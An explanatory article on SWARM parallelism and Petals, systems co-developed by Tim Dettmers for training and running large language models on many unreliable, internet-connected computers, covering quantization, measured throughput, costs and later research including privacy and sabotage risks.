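# Tim Dettmers and decentralized AI: SWARM parallelism and Petals

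## The problem, and Dettmers's part in the work

SWARM parallelism and Petals are systems for working with large neural networks on many small, ordinary computers instead of one big one. The computers often have different owners, sit far apart, exchange data over the internet and can drop out without warning. SWARM, published in 2023, trains new models, while Petals, which came out in 2022, runs and fine-tunes existing ones. Tim Dettmers, then at the University of Washington, developed both with Max Ryabinin, Alexander Borzunov and several others, most of them at the Russian technology company Yandex. They wanted to reduce the cost of working with the largest models, which need clusters of specialized hardware that only a few well-funded organizations can afford. Researchers elsewhere cannot train such models and often cannot run even the ones that are free to download.

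### Why a large model needs many GPUs

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer combines a large table of numbers, its parameters, with the numbers from the previous layer and passes the results, called activations, to the next. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write, it passes the text so far through all its layers, produces one new token, and starts again from the first layer for the next. Running a trained model like this is called inference. Training also requires a backward pass. After each batch of examples, the computer works from the last layer to the first to calculate gradients, which are numbers used to determine how each parameter should change. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model for a particular task, often with a few new parameters added and the old ones left unchanged.

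Graphics processing units (GPUs) do this arithmetic quickly, but only on numbers in their own memory. BLOOM, a language model that anyone may download, has 176 billion parameters. At 16 bits, or two bytes, each, they take up 352 gigabytes, the figure used in *PETALS* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022). A consumer graphics card has between 8 and 24 gigabytes of memory, so just holding BLOOM would take 44 of the smallest cards or 15 of the largest. Fine-tuning all of its parameters in the usual way would take almost 3 terabytes, because the GPUs must also store gradients and the optimizer's running statistics.

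A single GPU can run a model too large for its memory through offloading, which keeps the parameters in the computer's ordinary memory or on its disk and loads them onto the GPU a layer at a time. This is slow because the entire model has to pass through the GPU's connector for every token. Even with BLOOM compressed to one byte per parameter and a connector that moves 256 gigabits per second, one token takes 5.5 seconds. A user who processes thousands of texts in bulk can spread each loading over many of them, but a chatbot user has to wait through a full loading for every token of the reply.

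### Splitting the work, and the price of slow links

The alternative is to divide the work among many GPUs. In data parallelism, every worker holds the whole model and processes different data. The workers average their gradients at the end of each step so that all copies receive the same update. In pipeline parallelism, each worker holds only some consecutive layers, called a pipeline stage. It sends its activations to the worker with the next layers and, during training, sends gradients back to the worker with the previous layers.

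Either way, the workers spend part of their time communicating over the network. How long this takes depends on each link's bandwidth, the amount of data it carries per second, and its latency, the time a message takes to arrive. In *Training Transformers Together*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2022) give the bandwidth of links inside a computing cluster as 10 to 100 gigabits per second and that of a typical internet connection as 10 to 100 megabits per second, a thousand times less.

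Communication can cancel out the speed gained by adding GPUs, even when they aren't connected over the internet. In *8-Bit Approximations for Parallelism in Deep Learning*, Dettmers (2015) gave the example of AlexNet, an image-recognition network with 60 million parameters. One GPU of the time took under 100 milliseconds for a full forward and backward pass. Exchanging the gradients among four GPUs in the same machine took 128 milliseconds, so four GPUs with naive data parallelism would have been slower than one.

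Communication takes much longer over household links. In *SWARM Parallelism*, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) use the example of a model with 1 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of the field. At two bytes each, its gradients take up 2 gigabytes (16,000 megabits), which each participant has to send at every synchronization. This takes 160 seconds at 100 megabits per second, compared with 1.6 seconds over a 10-gigabit cluster link. Training takes tens of thousands of steps. For the 31,250 steps scheduled in *Training Transformers Together*, the transfers alone would take 58 days at the slower speed. For a model of BLOOM's size, a single exchange at that speed would take nearly eight hours.

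Sharding refines data parallelism by having each worker store only a slice of the parameters and fetch the rest as needed. This solves the memory problem but not the communication problem. Ryabinin and colleagues estimate its overhead at 5.5 minutes per forward and backward pass for the same model and link, and all workers have to wait for the one with the slowest connection.

Pipeline parallelism looks more promising because workers send activations over the network, and the volume of activations does not grow in proportion to the number of parameters. But if one worker in the chain disappears, the chain stops, and cheap computers can disappear at any moment. Cloud companies rent out spare machines, called preemptible instances, for between a tenth and a half of the normal price, but can take them back whenever they want. Volunteers switch off their PCs. The system also has to keep track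 of which of these computers, called peers, holds which layers, preferably without a central server that could itself fail.

For that last task, SWARM and Petals use a distributed hash table, a tool from file-sharing networks such as BitTorrent. It is a directory that the peers keep jointly. Each peer stores a small part of the directory and the addresses of a few other peers. A query passes from peer to peer until it reaches the one with the entry. The number of hops grows only with the logarithm of the number of peers, so a lookup among a million computers takes roughly twenty hops. Entries remain available when a few peers leave.

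### From crowdsourced training to Petals

This line of work began without Dettmers. In *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, Ryabinin and Gusev (2020) took inspiration from volunteer projects such as Folding@home, which simulates proteins on the public's PCs and in 2019 had about as much computing power as the world's fastest supercomputer. They observed that a hundred thousand desktops at $2,500 each would cost as much as the cluster behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and would have far more raw power. That power was difficult to use because the parts of a neural network constantly depend on one another's results, while protein simulations can be split into independent jobs.

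In Learning@home, Ryabinin and Gusev changed the neural network to suit the hardware. Each layer consists of many small sub-networks, called experts, on volunteers' machines. A selection function picks a handful of experts for each input, the hash table gives their addresses, and if one of them fails to respond, the system averages the outputs of the rest. Ryabinin and Gusev intended the method for home connections of about 100 megabits per second. But three years later, Ryabinin, Dettmers and others wrote that it worked only for particular architectures and needed at least 1 gigabit per second.

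The software stayed in use longer than the architecture. Hivemind, an open-source library for decentralized training, provides the hash table and the communication between peers. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a later decentralized training run, dates hivemind to April 2020 in its reference list and names ten authors, including Ryabinin, Borzunov and Gusev but not Dettmers.

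Dettmers co-wrote *Training Transformers Together*. In this public demonstration, Borzunov and colleagues used hivemind to train an image generator similar to OpenAI's DALL-E. The run lasted two and a half months, and 37 volunteers from outside the team each contributed at least ten minutes of computing. The model drew realistic images for some prompts and got the shapes wrong for others. The training still used data parallelism, which keeps a full copy of the model on every participant's machine, so it could not handle a model too big for one of those machines. The run was feasible only because the team had cut the number of distinct parameters about eightfold by letting groups of layers share them.

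SWARM was meant to remove that limit. An anonymous version of *SWARM Parallelism*, under review for the 2022 edition of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, already contained the analysis of communication overhead and the randomized pipelines at the core of the method. The paper appeared under its authors' names in January 2023 and at ICML, another major conference, that summer. By then, the first Petals paper had already come out, in September 2022, a few months after BLOOM. It applied the same approach to the easier job of using a model that somebody else had paid to train. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023), presented at the NeurIPS conference that December, gave a fuller account of Petals, including how a user's session can survive a server failure and how servers should divide the layers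 among themselves.

### What can be attributed to Dettmers

Ryabinin and Dettmers are listed as equal contributors on the SWARM paper. Dettmers is also listed as an equal contributor on the first Petals paper, along with Borzunov, Dmitry Baranchuk, Ryabinin and Younes Belkada. On its successor, he is fifth of eight authors and is not marked as an equal contributor. These credits don't show who devised the routing, wrote the code or ran each experiment.

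His earlier publications are a better guide. Both systems depend on quantization, which means storing or sending numbers with fewer bits, and their quantization methods come from papers of which Dettmers is the first or only author. His interest in it started with the bottleneck in the AlexNet example. In the 2015 paper, which he presented at ICLR the following year, he compressed gradients and activations from 32 bits to 8 before sending them between GPUs. Eight bits allow only 256 values, so he designed a format with a movable boundary between the bits for magnitude and the bits for precision, which can represent both large and very small values tolerably well. Image classifiers trained with the compressed numbers did about as well as those trained with 32-bit numbers. From his measurements, he predicted that 8-bit compression would let 96 GPUs run about 50 times faster than one GPU, compared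 with 23 times for 32-bit numbers.

SWARM and Petals compress their network traffic with blockwise quantization, a method from *8-bit Optimizers via Block-wise Quantization* by Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2021). Quantization to 8 bits replaces each number with the nearest entry in a table of 256 allowed values between −1 and 1. To make the numbers fit that range, the software first divides them all by the largest absolute value among them, so a single outlier can reduce the precision of the rest. If the largest number is 5 and nearly all the others are below 3, the table entries for the range from 3 to 5 go almost unused, which leaves fewer entries for the other numbers. Dettmers and his co-authors cut the data into blocks of 2,048 numbers and scale each block separately, so an outlier reduces precision only in its own block. If N is the largest absolute value in a block, the software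 stores N once and, for every number x in the block, the position of the table entry closest to x/N. Multiplying that entry by N gives back x, approximately. The method was originally meant to shrink the optimizer's statistics, which fell from 8 gigabytes to 2 for a 1-billion-parameter model. Applied to 16-bit activations sent over the internet, it halves the traffic, with little harm to training in the SWARM tests.

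Compressing the parameters themselves is harder, for a reason that Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) discovered in *LLM.int8()*. As language models grow, a few positions in their activations take on values up to twenty times larger than the rest. From about 6.7 billion parameters on, this happens in every layer. These outliers make up only around 0.1% of the activations, but the model depends on them. Setting them to zero worsened perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 600 to 1,000%, while removing the same number of random positions worsened it by about 0.1%. Ordinary 8-bit rounding has to cover the outliers' wide range, so it stores the other values less precisely. In a 13-billion-parameter model, it raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08.

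LLM.int8() splits each matrix multiplication in two. If any activation in a column exceeds 6, the method multiplies that whole column and the matching parameters in 16 bits. It multiplies the other 99.9% of the values in 8 bits, with a separate scaling factor for each row of activations and each column of parameters. It then adds the two results. Perplexity for the 13-billion-parameter model returned to 12.45. BLOOM's memory needs fell by a factor of 1.96, to about 180 gigabytes, which lets Petals spread the model over half as many servers. A year later, *QLoRA* (2023) reduced parameters to 4 bits with a format called NormalFloat. Because a trained network's parameters form roughly a bell curve around zero, NormalFloat places its 16 allowed values closer together near zero, so that each represents about the same number of parameters. The computer converts the parameters back to 16 bits just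 before multiplying.

None of these methods requires a decentralized network, and most people who use them have a single machine. The methods share a purpose with SWARM and Petals. In a blog post of January 27, 2026, *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers wrote that his main research goal was to "make the best AI available and accessible to anyone".

In the same post, Dettmers explains why he stopped doing this kind of work. While looking for a job after his years in Washington, he concluded that research on quantization, and on efficiency in general, had reached diminishing returns, and that chatbots would not raise productivity as much as he thought necessary. In August 2024 he "abandoned all previous work" and turned to coding agents, programs in which a language model finds and fixes software bugs by itself. His new colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI had expected help with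 efficient training and inference and were surprised not to get it. He published nothing for about a year, and illness then kept him from working for part of 2025. He and four colleagues released their coding agents in January 2026. The project began on 32 GPUs, and anyone with a few GPU-days of compute can adapt the agents to a private codebase.

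## SWARM parallelism: the analysis and the training experiments

SWARM stands for Stochastically Wired Adaptively Rebalanced Model Parallelism. It is a form of pipeline parallelism in which several interchangeable peers hold each stage, so each piece of training data can take a different route through the model. Ryabinin and colleagues based the design on the observation that as a large model's layers get wider, computation grows faster than the traffic between stages.

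### The square-cube law

In a simple pipeline, each stage multiplies an n-by-n table of inputs by an n-by-n table of parameters and sends the result to the next stage. The result has n² entries, and each takes n multiplications to calculate, so the stage does about n³ operations but sends only n² numbers. If n doubles, the computation takes eight times as long and the transfer four times as long, so the GPU spends a larger share of its time computing. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law, after the principle in physics that an object's volume grows faster than its surface area.

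In a real language model, the width of the layers (how many numbers represent each token) can grow while the number of tokens in a batch stays the same. Both exponents then drop by one, so most of the computation grows with the square of the width and the activations grow in proportion to it. The "base" version of BERT, an early Google language model, has a width of 768, and GPT-3 has a width of 12,288, which is 16 times as large. A GPT-3 layer therefore sends 16 times as many activations but needs about 250 times as much computation. This is slightly below 16², or 256, because part of the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another, grows more slowly. For 512 tokens at 16 bits per number, the BERT layer sends 0.8 megabytes and the GPT-3 layer sends 12.6 megabytes. At 500 megabits per second, these transfers take about 13 and 200 milliseconds.

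To check the law, the team put 12 layers on 12 servers, each with one V100, an older data-center GPU, and limited the links to 500 megabits per second. With BERT-sized layers, the GPUs computed for 66 milliseconds per batch and waited 298 milliseconds for the network, so they were busy 18.0% of the time. With GPT-3-sized layers, they computed for 5,317 milliseconds and waited for 1,158, so they were busy 82.1% of the time. Waiting time grew only fourfold because the software sends data in the background while the GPU works. Computing time grew about 80-fold, well short of 250-fold, probably because GPUs handle large tables more efficiently than small ones.

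The team then added latency to the links. A delay of 100 milliseconds for a round trip is typical of machines on different continents.

| Added round-trip latency | GPU busy, width 768 | GPU busy, width 4,096 | GPU busy, width 12,288 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 32.1% | 82.1% |
| 10 ms | 11.8% | 28.9% | 79.3% |
| 100 ms | 2.8% | 14.9% | 60.2% |
| 200 ms | 1.5% | 10.1% | 48.5% |

These percentages measure the share of time a GPU spends running the model. Cluster operators often use a stricter measure, the share of its theoretical peak speed that a GPU reaches, and the same machines would score lower on it. The servers were in one data center with artificially slowed links, so the test did not include the fluctuations of a real internet connection.

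Other researchers have since built on the law. In *ResBM*, Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues (2026) compare cluster links of about 300 gigabits per second with consumer connections of about 1 gigabit. They treat 300-fold as a rough upper bound on how much pipeline training over the internet would need to compress its traffic to keep up, because larger models spend more time computing, and data can be transferred during that time.

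### The traffic that the law leaves out

The law applies to the activations passed from one stage to the next and the gradients passed back, but not to the averaging of gradients among peers that hold the same stage. Every parameter has a gradient, and the number of parameters in a layer grows with the square of its width, about as fast as the computation per token. Wider layers therefore don't reduce the communication needed for averaging relative to computation, but larger batches do, because the peers average only once per batch.

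In one SWARM test, sixteen V100s with 500-megabit links trained four GPT-3-sized layers at 0.619 sequences per second, and each round of averaging took 442 seconds. With a batch of 1,000 sequences, the GPUs would process data for 27 minutes and then average for more than 7, so averaging would take about a fifth of the total time. A batch of 4,000 would reduce that to about 6%.

Senghaas (2025), in *DiLoCo-SWARM*, used formulas, not measurements, to estimate how averaging's share of the traffic changes with model size. For eight workers in two stages, averaging accounts for 7.7% of the traffic for GPT-2 Small, which has about 180 million parameters in this setup, and 83.6% for GPT-3. Senghaas also tried averaging every 50 steps instead of every step. On GPT-2 Small, the final perplexity was practically unchanged, at 30.15 compared with 30.22, although all eight GPUs were in one machine.

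Ryabinin, Dettmers and their co-authors reduced this traffic through layer sharing, in which several consecutive layers use the same parameters. In the version of the paper submitted to ICLR, each pipeline stage applies a single layer 12 times, so the peers do the computation of 12 layers but average the gradients of only one. The model has far fewer distinct parameters than an ordinary model that requires the same amount of computation, and it will usually perform worse.

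### How SWARM moves data through the peers

A conventional pipeline runs at the speed of its slowest worker and stops if any worker disappears. SWARM avoids both problems by choosing routes through the workers during training.

Programs called trainers, which need no GPU, divide the training data into small portions called microbatches. A trainer sends each microbatch to a peer in the first stage, then sends the resulting activations to a peer in the second, and so on. It keeps a running estimate of each peer's speed from its response times and distributes work in proportion to speed. Response times include network delays, so a trainer also tends to send more work to nearby peers. If a peer fails to respond, the trainer temporarily bans it, resets its speed estimate and gives the work to another peer in the same stage. Each peer keeps a queue of microbatches so that its GPU stays busy when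 the next one arrives late.

On the backward pass, each peer adds up the gradients for its own parameters. The parameters stay fixed until the swarm has processed a full batch of a set size. The peers in each stage then average their gradients and all apply the same update. A peer that has fallen behind must download the current parameters from its neighbors before it can rejoin. Random routing therefore affects which machine does a calculation, but the updates are the same as in conventional synchronous training. The exception is an option that lets peers start on the next batch while they are still calculating the update for the last one. This saves time, but the peers then work with slightly outdated parameters.

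Rerouting cannot help much if one stage loses most of its peers, because all data must pass through every stage. SWARM therefore moves peers between stages. At a fixed interval, 300 seconds in the ICLR version, the peers compare the queue lengths at each stage. A peer from the least loaded stage then moves to the most loaded one and downloads that stage's parameters. New peers also join the most loaded stage. Training can continue as long as every stage has at least one working peer and at least one trainer is running.

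To evaluate this rebalancing, Ryabinin and colleagues simulated a pipeline using a 32-hour record of rented GPUs joining and leaving one of their training runs. For each departure in the record, they removed a machine from a randomly chosen stage. The pipeline reached 95.8% of the optimal throughput with rebalancing and 82.7% without it.

In *Go With The Flow*, Blagoev, Cox and colleagues (2025) tested SWARM under harsher conditions. They simulated 18 machines on five GPUs, with links of 50 to 500 megabits per second, and made machines crash at random. With a small GPT-like model and equally powerful machines, SWARM completed 8.0 microbatches per training step without crashes. At a crash rate of 10% per step, it completed 4.5, and the time per microbatch rose from 0.68 to 1.77 minutes. Blagoev and colleagues attribute part of the drop to crashes during the backward pass, after which SWARM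 must resend the microbatch through the whole pipeline. They also object that SWARM assumes every peer has the same amount of memory. Their own system, which repairs only the broken part of the route, completed 6.4 microbatches at the same crash rate. At that rate, a machine lasts about ten steps on average, so the results are more relevant to very unstable volunteers than to cloud machines that run for hours.

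### Comparison with conventional systems

Even if nothing crashes, the flexible routing adds overhead. Ryabinin and colleagues measured it on 16 identical V100s by comparing SWARM with two established systems, GPipe (a conventional pipeline) and ZeRO-Offload (which combines data parallelism with offloading).

With GPT-3-sized layers and no added latency, GPipe was slightly faster than SWARM, at 0.633 sequences per second versus 0.619. When the team added about 100 milliseconds of fluctuating latency, GPipe fell to 0.477 and SWARM to 0.558. SWARM probably slowed less because of its queues. The difference was larger with layers 4,096 wide, where SWARM processed 2.16 sequences per second and GPipe 0.96.

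ZeRO-Offload beat both at that width, processing 3.08 sequences per second regardless of latency, since it sends no activations over the network. But with GPT-3-sized layers it processed only 0.382, and each round of averaging took more than 25 minutes. SWARM's advantage thus depends on both large layers and poor connections. Its developers advise against using it on uniform, reliable clusters, where standard methods are more effective, and suggest sharded data parallelism for models below about 1 billion parameters.

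### Four weeks on 400 cheap GPUs

The largest experiment used 400 preemptible T4s, which are low-power data-center GPUs. Ryabinin and colleagues trained a language model with 1.01 billion shared parameters, which needs about as much computation as an ordinary model with 13 billion. For comparison, they trained the same model with conventional data parallelism and offloading on 128 A100s, which are much more powerful. The experiment took about four weeks.

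The two models had similar learning curves, with about the same error on the training text after the same number of training steps. Since SWARM is designed to produce the same updates as conventional training, this mainly confirms that the software works as intended on machines that come and go. The comparison doesn't measure speed, because it was made per step rather than per hour.

In a separate speed test, the team compared the actual throughput of each group of machines with the throughput it would have if communication took no time. The A100 group in this test had 56 GPUs.

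| Machines | With layer sharing: actual / ideal, samples per second | Without layer sharing: actual / ideal, samples per second |
|---|---|---|
| 400 T4s | 17.6 / 19.2 | 8.8 / 19.3 |
| 56 A100s | 16.9 / 25.5 | 8.0 / 25.1 |

With shared layers, the T4s lost only 8% of their speed to communication. Without sharing, they lost more than half, and the A100s lost two thirds. The second column is more relevant to ordinary language models, most of which do not share layers. Faster GPUs lose a larger share of their speed because they finish their calculations sooner and then wait for the same network.

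SWARM could also combine the two groups. With shared layers, the combined group processed 27.3 samples per second, about four fifths of the sum of their separate speeds. A conventional pipeline would have limited the A100s to the speed of the T4s.

The abstract describes training on T4s with "less than 200 Mb/s network", which refers to the network used for training. In the throughput test, a T4 needed 318 megabits per second for uploads and 398 for downloads to stay fully busy, even with shared layers and 8-bit compression. The ICLR version had the same measurements, but its abstract said "less than 400Mb/s". All of these figures exceed the 10 to 100 megabits per second of a typical internet connection. A volunteer with a T4 on such a connection could still take part, but the GPU would be idle much of the time.

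### Compressing the activations further

8-bit compression halves the traffic between machines. To reduce it further, Ryabinin and colleagues changed the network itself at the points where data passes from one machine to another. One method, a bottleneck, adds a small layer that learns to represent the activations with fewer numbers, and a second layer on the receiving machine that expands them again. The other, maxout, divides the activations into groups of neighboring numbers and sends only the largest from each group.

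They tested both on a 253-million-parameter model whose perplexity on held-out web text was 19.7 without compression. With two stages, halving the activations did not raise perplexity. Reducing them to a quarter with maxout raised it to 20.5 with two stages (4%) and 21.3 with four (8%). The bottleneck did much worse with four stages, at 28.9. Errors seem to build up as the data crosses more compressed boundaries, which is a problem for a method meant to spread large models over many machines.

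Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Subspace Networks* that communication between stages still severely limited SWARM and similar methods. They have proposed ways to compress activations about a hundredfold, as have Aboudib and colleagues.

### Costs, and the step from rented machines to volunteers

The case for SWARM is partly financial. Ryabinin and colleagues trained ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, until it reached a fixed loss. This cost $498 on preemptible T4s and $1,374 on reliable V100s, a saving of 64%. The saving comes from both a cheaper type of GPU and a cheaper way of renting it. ALBERT shares its layers, which reduces the gradient data that GPUs must exchange, so the result may not carry over to models that don't share layers.

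Prices per GPU-hour can also leave out network costs. *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper Ryabinin worked on about training with volunteers, found that placing preemptible GPUs in different regions of a major cloud provider could add more than $3,000 a month in traffic charges to a hardware cost of $2,074. A team can avoid these charges by staying within one region or choosing a provider that does not bill for traffic. But staying in one region limits the supply of cheap machines, and SWARM was developed partly to draw on several regions.

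The large experiment ran entirely on rented data-center GPUs controlled by a single team. These could become unavailable at short notice, as volunteers' computers can, but the experiment did not test whether hundreds of strangers would keep their PCs on for four weeks, or how well the system would cope with household connections.

No one tried to sabotage the training experiments. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SENTINEL* that SWARM peers accept activations and gradients from one another without checking them. A malicious participant could return random numbers or flip the signs of some values, and the damage might not show until several stages later, where an honest peer could be blamed.

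## Petals: running a large model on other people's computers

Petals uses the same kind of pipeline as SWARM, but to run a model that is already trained. Volunteers' computers, called servers, each hold some of the model's layers. A user runs a smaller program, the client, which sends text through the servers and gets new text back. One computer can be both a server and a client. Nobody updates the model's parameters, so servers with the same layers don't have to average gradients, which took up much of SWARM's traffic. But each new token requires another pass through the entire model.

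### The path of one token

BLOOM consists of 70 large layers, called blocks, and an embedding table that turns each token into a list of 14,336 numbers. The client needs 12 gigabytes of memory, mostly to store this table. To process a token, the client looks up its numbers and sends them to the first server in a chain. That server, which might hold blocks 1 to 7, runs the numbers through its blocks and passes the result to a server that holds the next ones. The server that holds block 70 sends its result back to the client, which calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one and sends it through the chain.

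Early versions routed every intermediate result through the client. Since version 2.0.0, servers have also sent their results directly to one another, according to the release notes (*Releases*) from BigScience, the research collaboration that created BLOOM and publishes the Petals code. The client still receives copies, which it needs if a server fails.

The project's slogan is that Petals runs language models "at home, BitTorrent-style". As in BitTorrent, each peer holds part of a large file or model, and peers find one another through a distributed hash table, with no central server. A BitTorrent user can download the pieces in any order and no longer needs the other peers once the download is complete, but a Petals user never downloads most of the model and relies on the peers to process data in a fixed order for every token. One slow server therefore delays the whole reply, and strangers'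 computers handle whatever the user is writing.

### Why latency matters more than bandwidth

At two bytes per number, the activations for one BLOOM token take up about 28 kilobytes. A 100-megabit-per-second connection sends them in about 2 milliseconds, while a round trip between continents can take 100 milliseconds.

Borzunov and colleagues measured the effects of bandwidth and latency on servers with artificially slowed links. With BLOOM on three A100s, reducing the bandwidth from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits per second lowered the speed only from 1.71 to 1.66 tokens per second. Adding 100 milliseconds of latency lowered it to 1.23. With twelve smaller virtual servers, the lower bandwidth made no difference, but the added latency cut the speed from 1.24 to 0.57. The latency therefore added about 0.2 seconds per token with three servers and almost a second with twelve.

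The delay grows with the number of servers in the chain, so Petals tries to fit as many blocks as possible on each one. Storing BLOOM's parameters in 8 bits with LLM.int8() reduces the number of 8-gigabyte machines needed from 44 to 22. That halves the number of network trips and makes it less likely that some machine in the chain will fail. In the first Petals paper's tests, BLOOM averaged 70.3% on three language benchmarks with 8-bit parameters and 70.1% with 16-bit ones, and the 8-bit version was about 5% slower when generating one text at a time. Petals later adopted the 4-bit format from *QLoRA*. BigScience says this saves about another 40% of GPU memory and roughly doubles the speed, with a small loss of quality.

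### Replacing a failed server

To process a new token, each block's attention mechanism needs numbers called keys and values from all the earlier tokens. Servers cache these because recalculating them for every token would be slow. If a server disconnects, its cache is lost. The client could rebuild it by rerunning the text from the beginning, but in a long session another server might fail before the client catches up.

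Petals therefore keeps a second cache on the client, containing all the inputs that each server has received during the session. When a server fails, the client looks for another server with the same blocks, or several that together cover them. It sends the stored inputs in one go, and the replacement recalculates the missing keys and values while the other servers keep their caches and wait.

Borzunov and colleagues tested this with a smaller, 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, split across four old gaming GPUs in one machine. They made transfers between stages fail at random and measured speed in steps per second for sequences of 1,024 tokens.

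| Method | No failures | 0.1% of transfers fail | 1% of transfers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server caches only, restart after a failure | 15.5 | 0.48 | Not finished after an hour |
| No caches, recalculate everything for each token | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Petals, with both caches | 10.7 | 7.76 | 2.17 |

A sequence of this length requires about 4,100 transfers. If 1% of them fail, an uninterrupted run is practically impossible, so the restarting method never finishes. Petals has a failure about every 25 tokens and keeps going. Petals was slower than the restarting method when nothing failed, which its developers attribute to less mature software. For sequences of only 128 tokens, recalculating everything was about as fast as Petals at the 1% failure rate (3.44 steps per second compared with 3.38).

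### Choosing a chain and dividing up the blocks

SWARM spreads training data over many routes. A person waiting for a reply needs one fast route, so a Petals client looks for the chain of servers with the shortest total time. Servers publish their computing speed, and the client measures how long each takes to respond. It then treats the choice as a shortest-path problem, like a navigation program choosing roads, and updates the answer in the background as servers come and go. Version 2.0.0 added two factors to the calculation: the delays between servers and the memory each has left for caches. BigScience acknowledges that before this change, a client could end up with a slow chain of distant servers.

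Each server chooses its own blocks. The total speed of the servers holding a block limits how much data can pass through it, and the slowest block limits the entire swarm. A new server therefore looks up these totals in the hash table and loads the run of consecutive blocks where capacity is lowest. After that, it periodically checks whether to switch blocks by simulating how the other servers would respond, and it switches only if the swarm's total throughput would rise by at least 20%. With a lower threshold, servers would switch too often, and each switch wipes the caches for the blocks involved.

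Borzunov and colleagues tested these rules on 206 simulated servers that switched on and off in a daily cycle, with between 15 and 110 active at a time. Throughput mostly stayed within 10 to 15% of the best possible. When servers chose blocks at random and never moved, the swarm usually had no complete copy of the model and produced nothing. When servers chose well on arrival but never moved, the swarm worked while servers were joining, then failed when too many holders of the same block left.

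### Fine-tuning

Users can fine-tune the model too, but the client has to store and train any new parameters itself. In prompt tuning, for example, these are a few lists of numbers placed in front of the embedded text. To classify texts, the client also adds a small final layer that turns the model's output into a category.

The client sends a batch of examples through the chain, compares the results with the correct answers and sends gradients back through the servers in reverse order. The servers pass these on without updating their own blocks, and the client uses the returned gradients to adjust the prompt. Many people can therefore train for different tasks on the same servers without interfering with one another. Failures are easier to handle than during text generation, because there is no cache to restore and the client can repeat the request.

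Prompt tuning BLOOM on three A100s ran at 196 to 293 tokens per second on the forward pass and 57 to 85 on the backward pass, depending on batch size and prompt length. A user can then publish the newly trained parameters, which are far fewer than the model's own, for others to download.

### Speed compared with offloading

The most realistic test in the two Petals papers ran BLOOM on 14 servers in Europe and North America. Some were in university labs and some were personal machines, with connections of 100 to 1,000 megabits per second, and four were behind firewalls. They generated 0.83 tokens per second, while offloading on a single GPU could reach at most 0.18. A single machine with three A100s and fast internal links reached 2.46, so BLOOM ran at about a third of that speed when spread over the internet and weaker hardware.

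Real offloading software was much slower than the theoretical limit. Borzunov and colleagues measured 0.0495 tokens per second for BLOOM on an A100. They also ran Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in 4-bit form on three T4s. Petals generated 2.29 tokens per second over fast links and 1.57 with 100 milliseconds of latency, compared with 0.139 for offloading.

The advantage nearly disappears in bulk processing. With 64 texts of 128 tokens each, the 14 servers processed 179 tokens per second, and the theoretical limit for offloading was 170. That comparison favors Petals, because it sets 14 GPUs against one. The first Petals paper estimates that offloading with three A100s could process up to 325 tokens per second, while Petals processed 254 on the same number of GPUs. Someone with many documents to process and enough ordinary memory to hold the model may be better off offloading on their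 own machine.

Borzunov and colleagues also considered a group in which everybody contributes a GPU and everybody uses the model at once. With ten servers, each with one RTX 3090 gaming card, ten simultaneous users got 1.17 tokens per second each over fast links. At 100 megabits per second and 100 milliseconds of latency, they got 0.34 each, or about one token every three seconds. This is too slow for a comfortable conversation, but eight times as fast as each user would get with offloading on the same card.

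### Later tests and attempts to improve the routing

Bandwidth matters more when a server handles many texts at once. In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran Petals on three gaming GPUs in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. They generated 32 texts at once with a 30-billion-parameter model, so each server sent 416 kilobytes per step. Communication took 57% of the time, compared with 18% when the machines were in one data center.

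Their own system, BloomBee, extends Petals. It compresses the activations without losing information and splits each batch so that a GPU can work on one part while the computer sends another. On simulated 20-megabit links, it produced 67 tokens per second, 1.76 times as many as Petals. On faster links the gains were smaller, and BloomBee often switched off some of these techniques because they no longer saved time.

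Other researchers have criticized the way Petals allocates work. *Parallax* (2025), which presents a competing system, faults Petals for letting each client pick its own chain of servers, with no global scheduling of requests. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025) studies how the choice of blocks affects the routes available later. A server's memory has to hold both its blocks and a cache for every user it serves. Holding too many blocks makes new users wait for cache space, while holding too few makes chains longer and every token slower.

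Sun and colleagues first decide how many simultaneous requests, R, the system should support. A server with memory M then loads M/(s + cR) blocks, rounded down, where s is the size of a block and c is the size of one user's cache for that block. For 8-bit BLOOM and texts of 2,048 tokens, an 80-gigabyte GPU could hold about 30 blocks for one user but only about 16 for twenty users. The method then covers the model with the fastest servers first. When a request arrives, it picks a route based on waiting time and processing time.

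In experiments on a modified version of Petals and in simulations, this reduced inference times by 60 to 80%. The experiments used three A100s in one machine, one of them divided into seven smaller virtual GPUs, with artificial delays between groups. All traffic went through the client, as in early versions of Petals, so the gain could differ when servers are linked directly.

In *An Explorative Study on Distributed Computing Techniques in Training and Inference*, Hakim and Hasan (2025) proposed choosing chains with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions. They did not compare it with the original routing. They wrote that the public swarm did not accept their modified client and that they lacked the resources to set up a private one.

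### Privacy, false results and free riders

The developers acknowledge that the server running the first blocks can recover the user's text, because it receives the tokens' embeddings and anyone can download the table that links embeddings to tokens. They advise people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust or to set up a private swarm, for example among several research labs. For the longer term, they suggest cryptographic methods that compute on hidden data, or hardware that shields data from the computer's owner.

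*Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) examines how a participant in such a system can reconstruct other people's prompts, and concludes that the most common defenses do not eliminate the risk. Its authors informed the Petals developers 60 days before publication and urged them to warn users against entering sensitive information.

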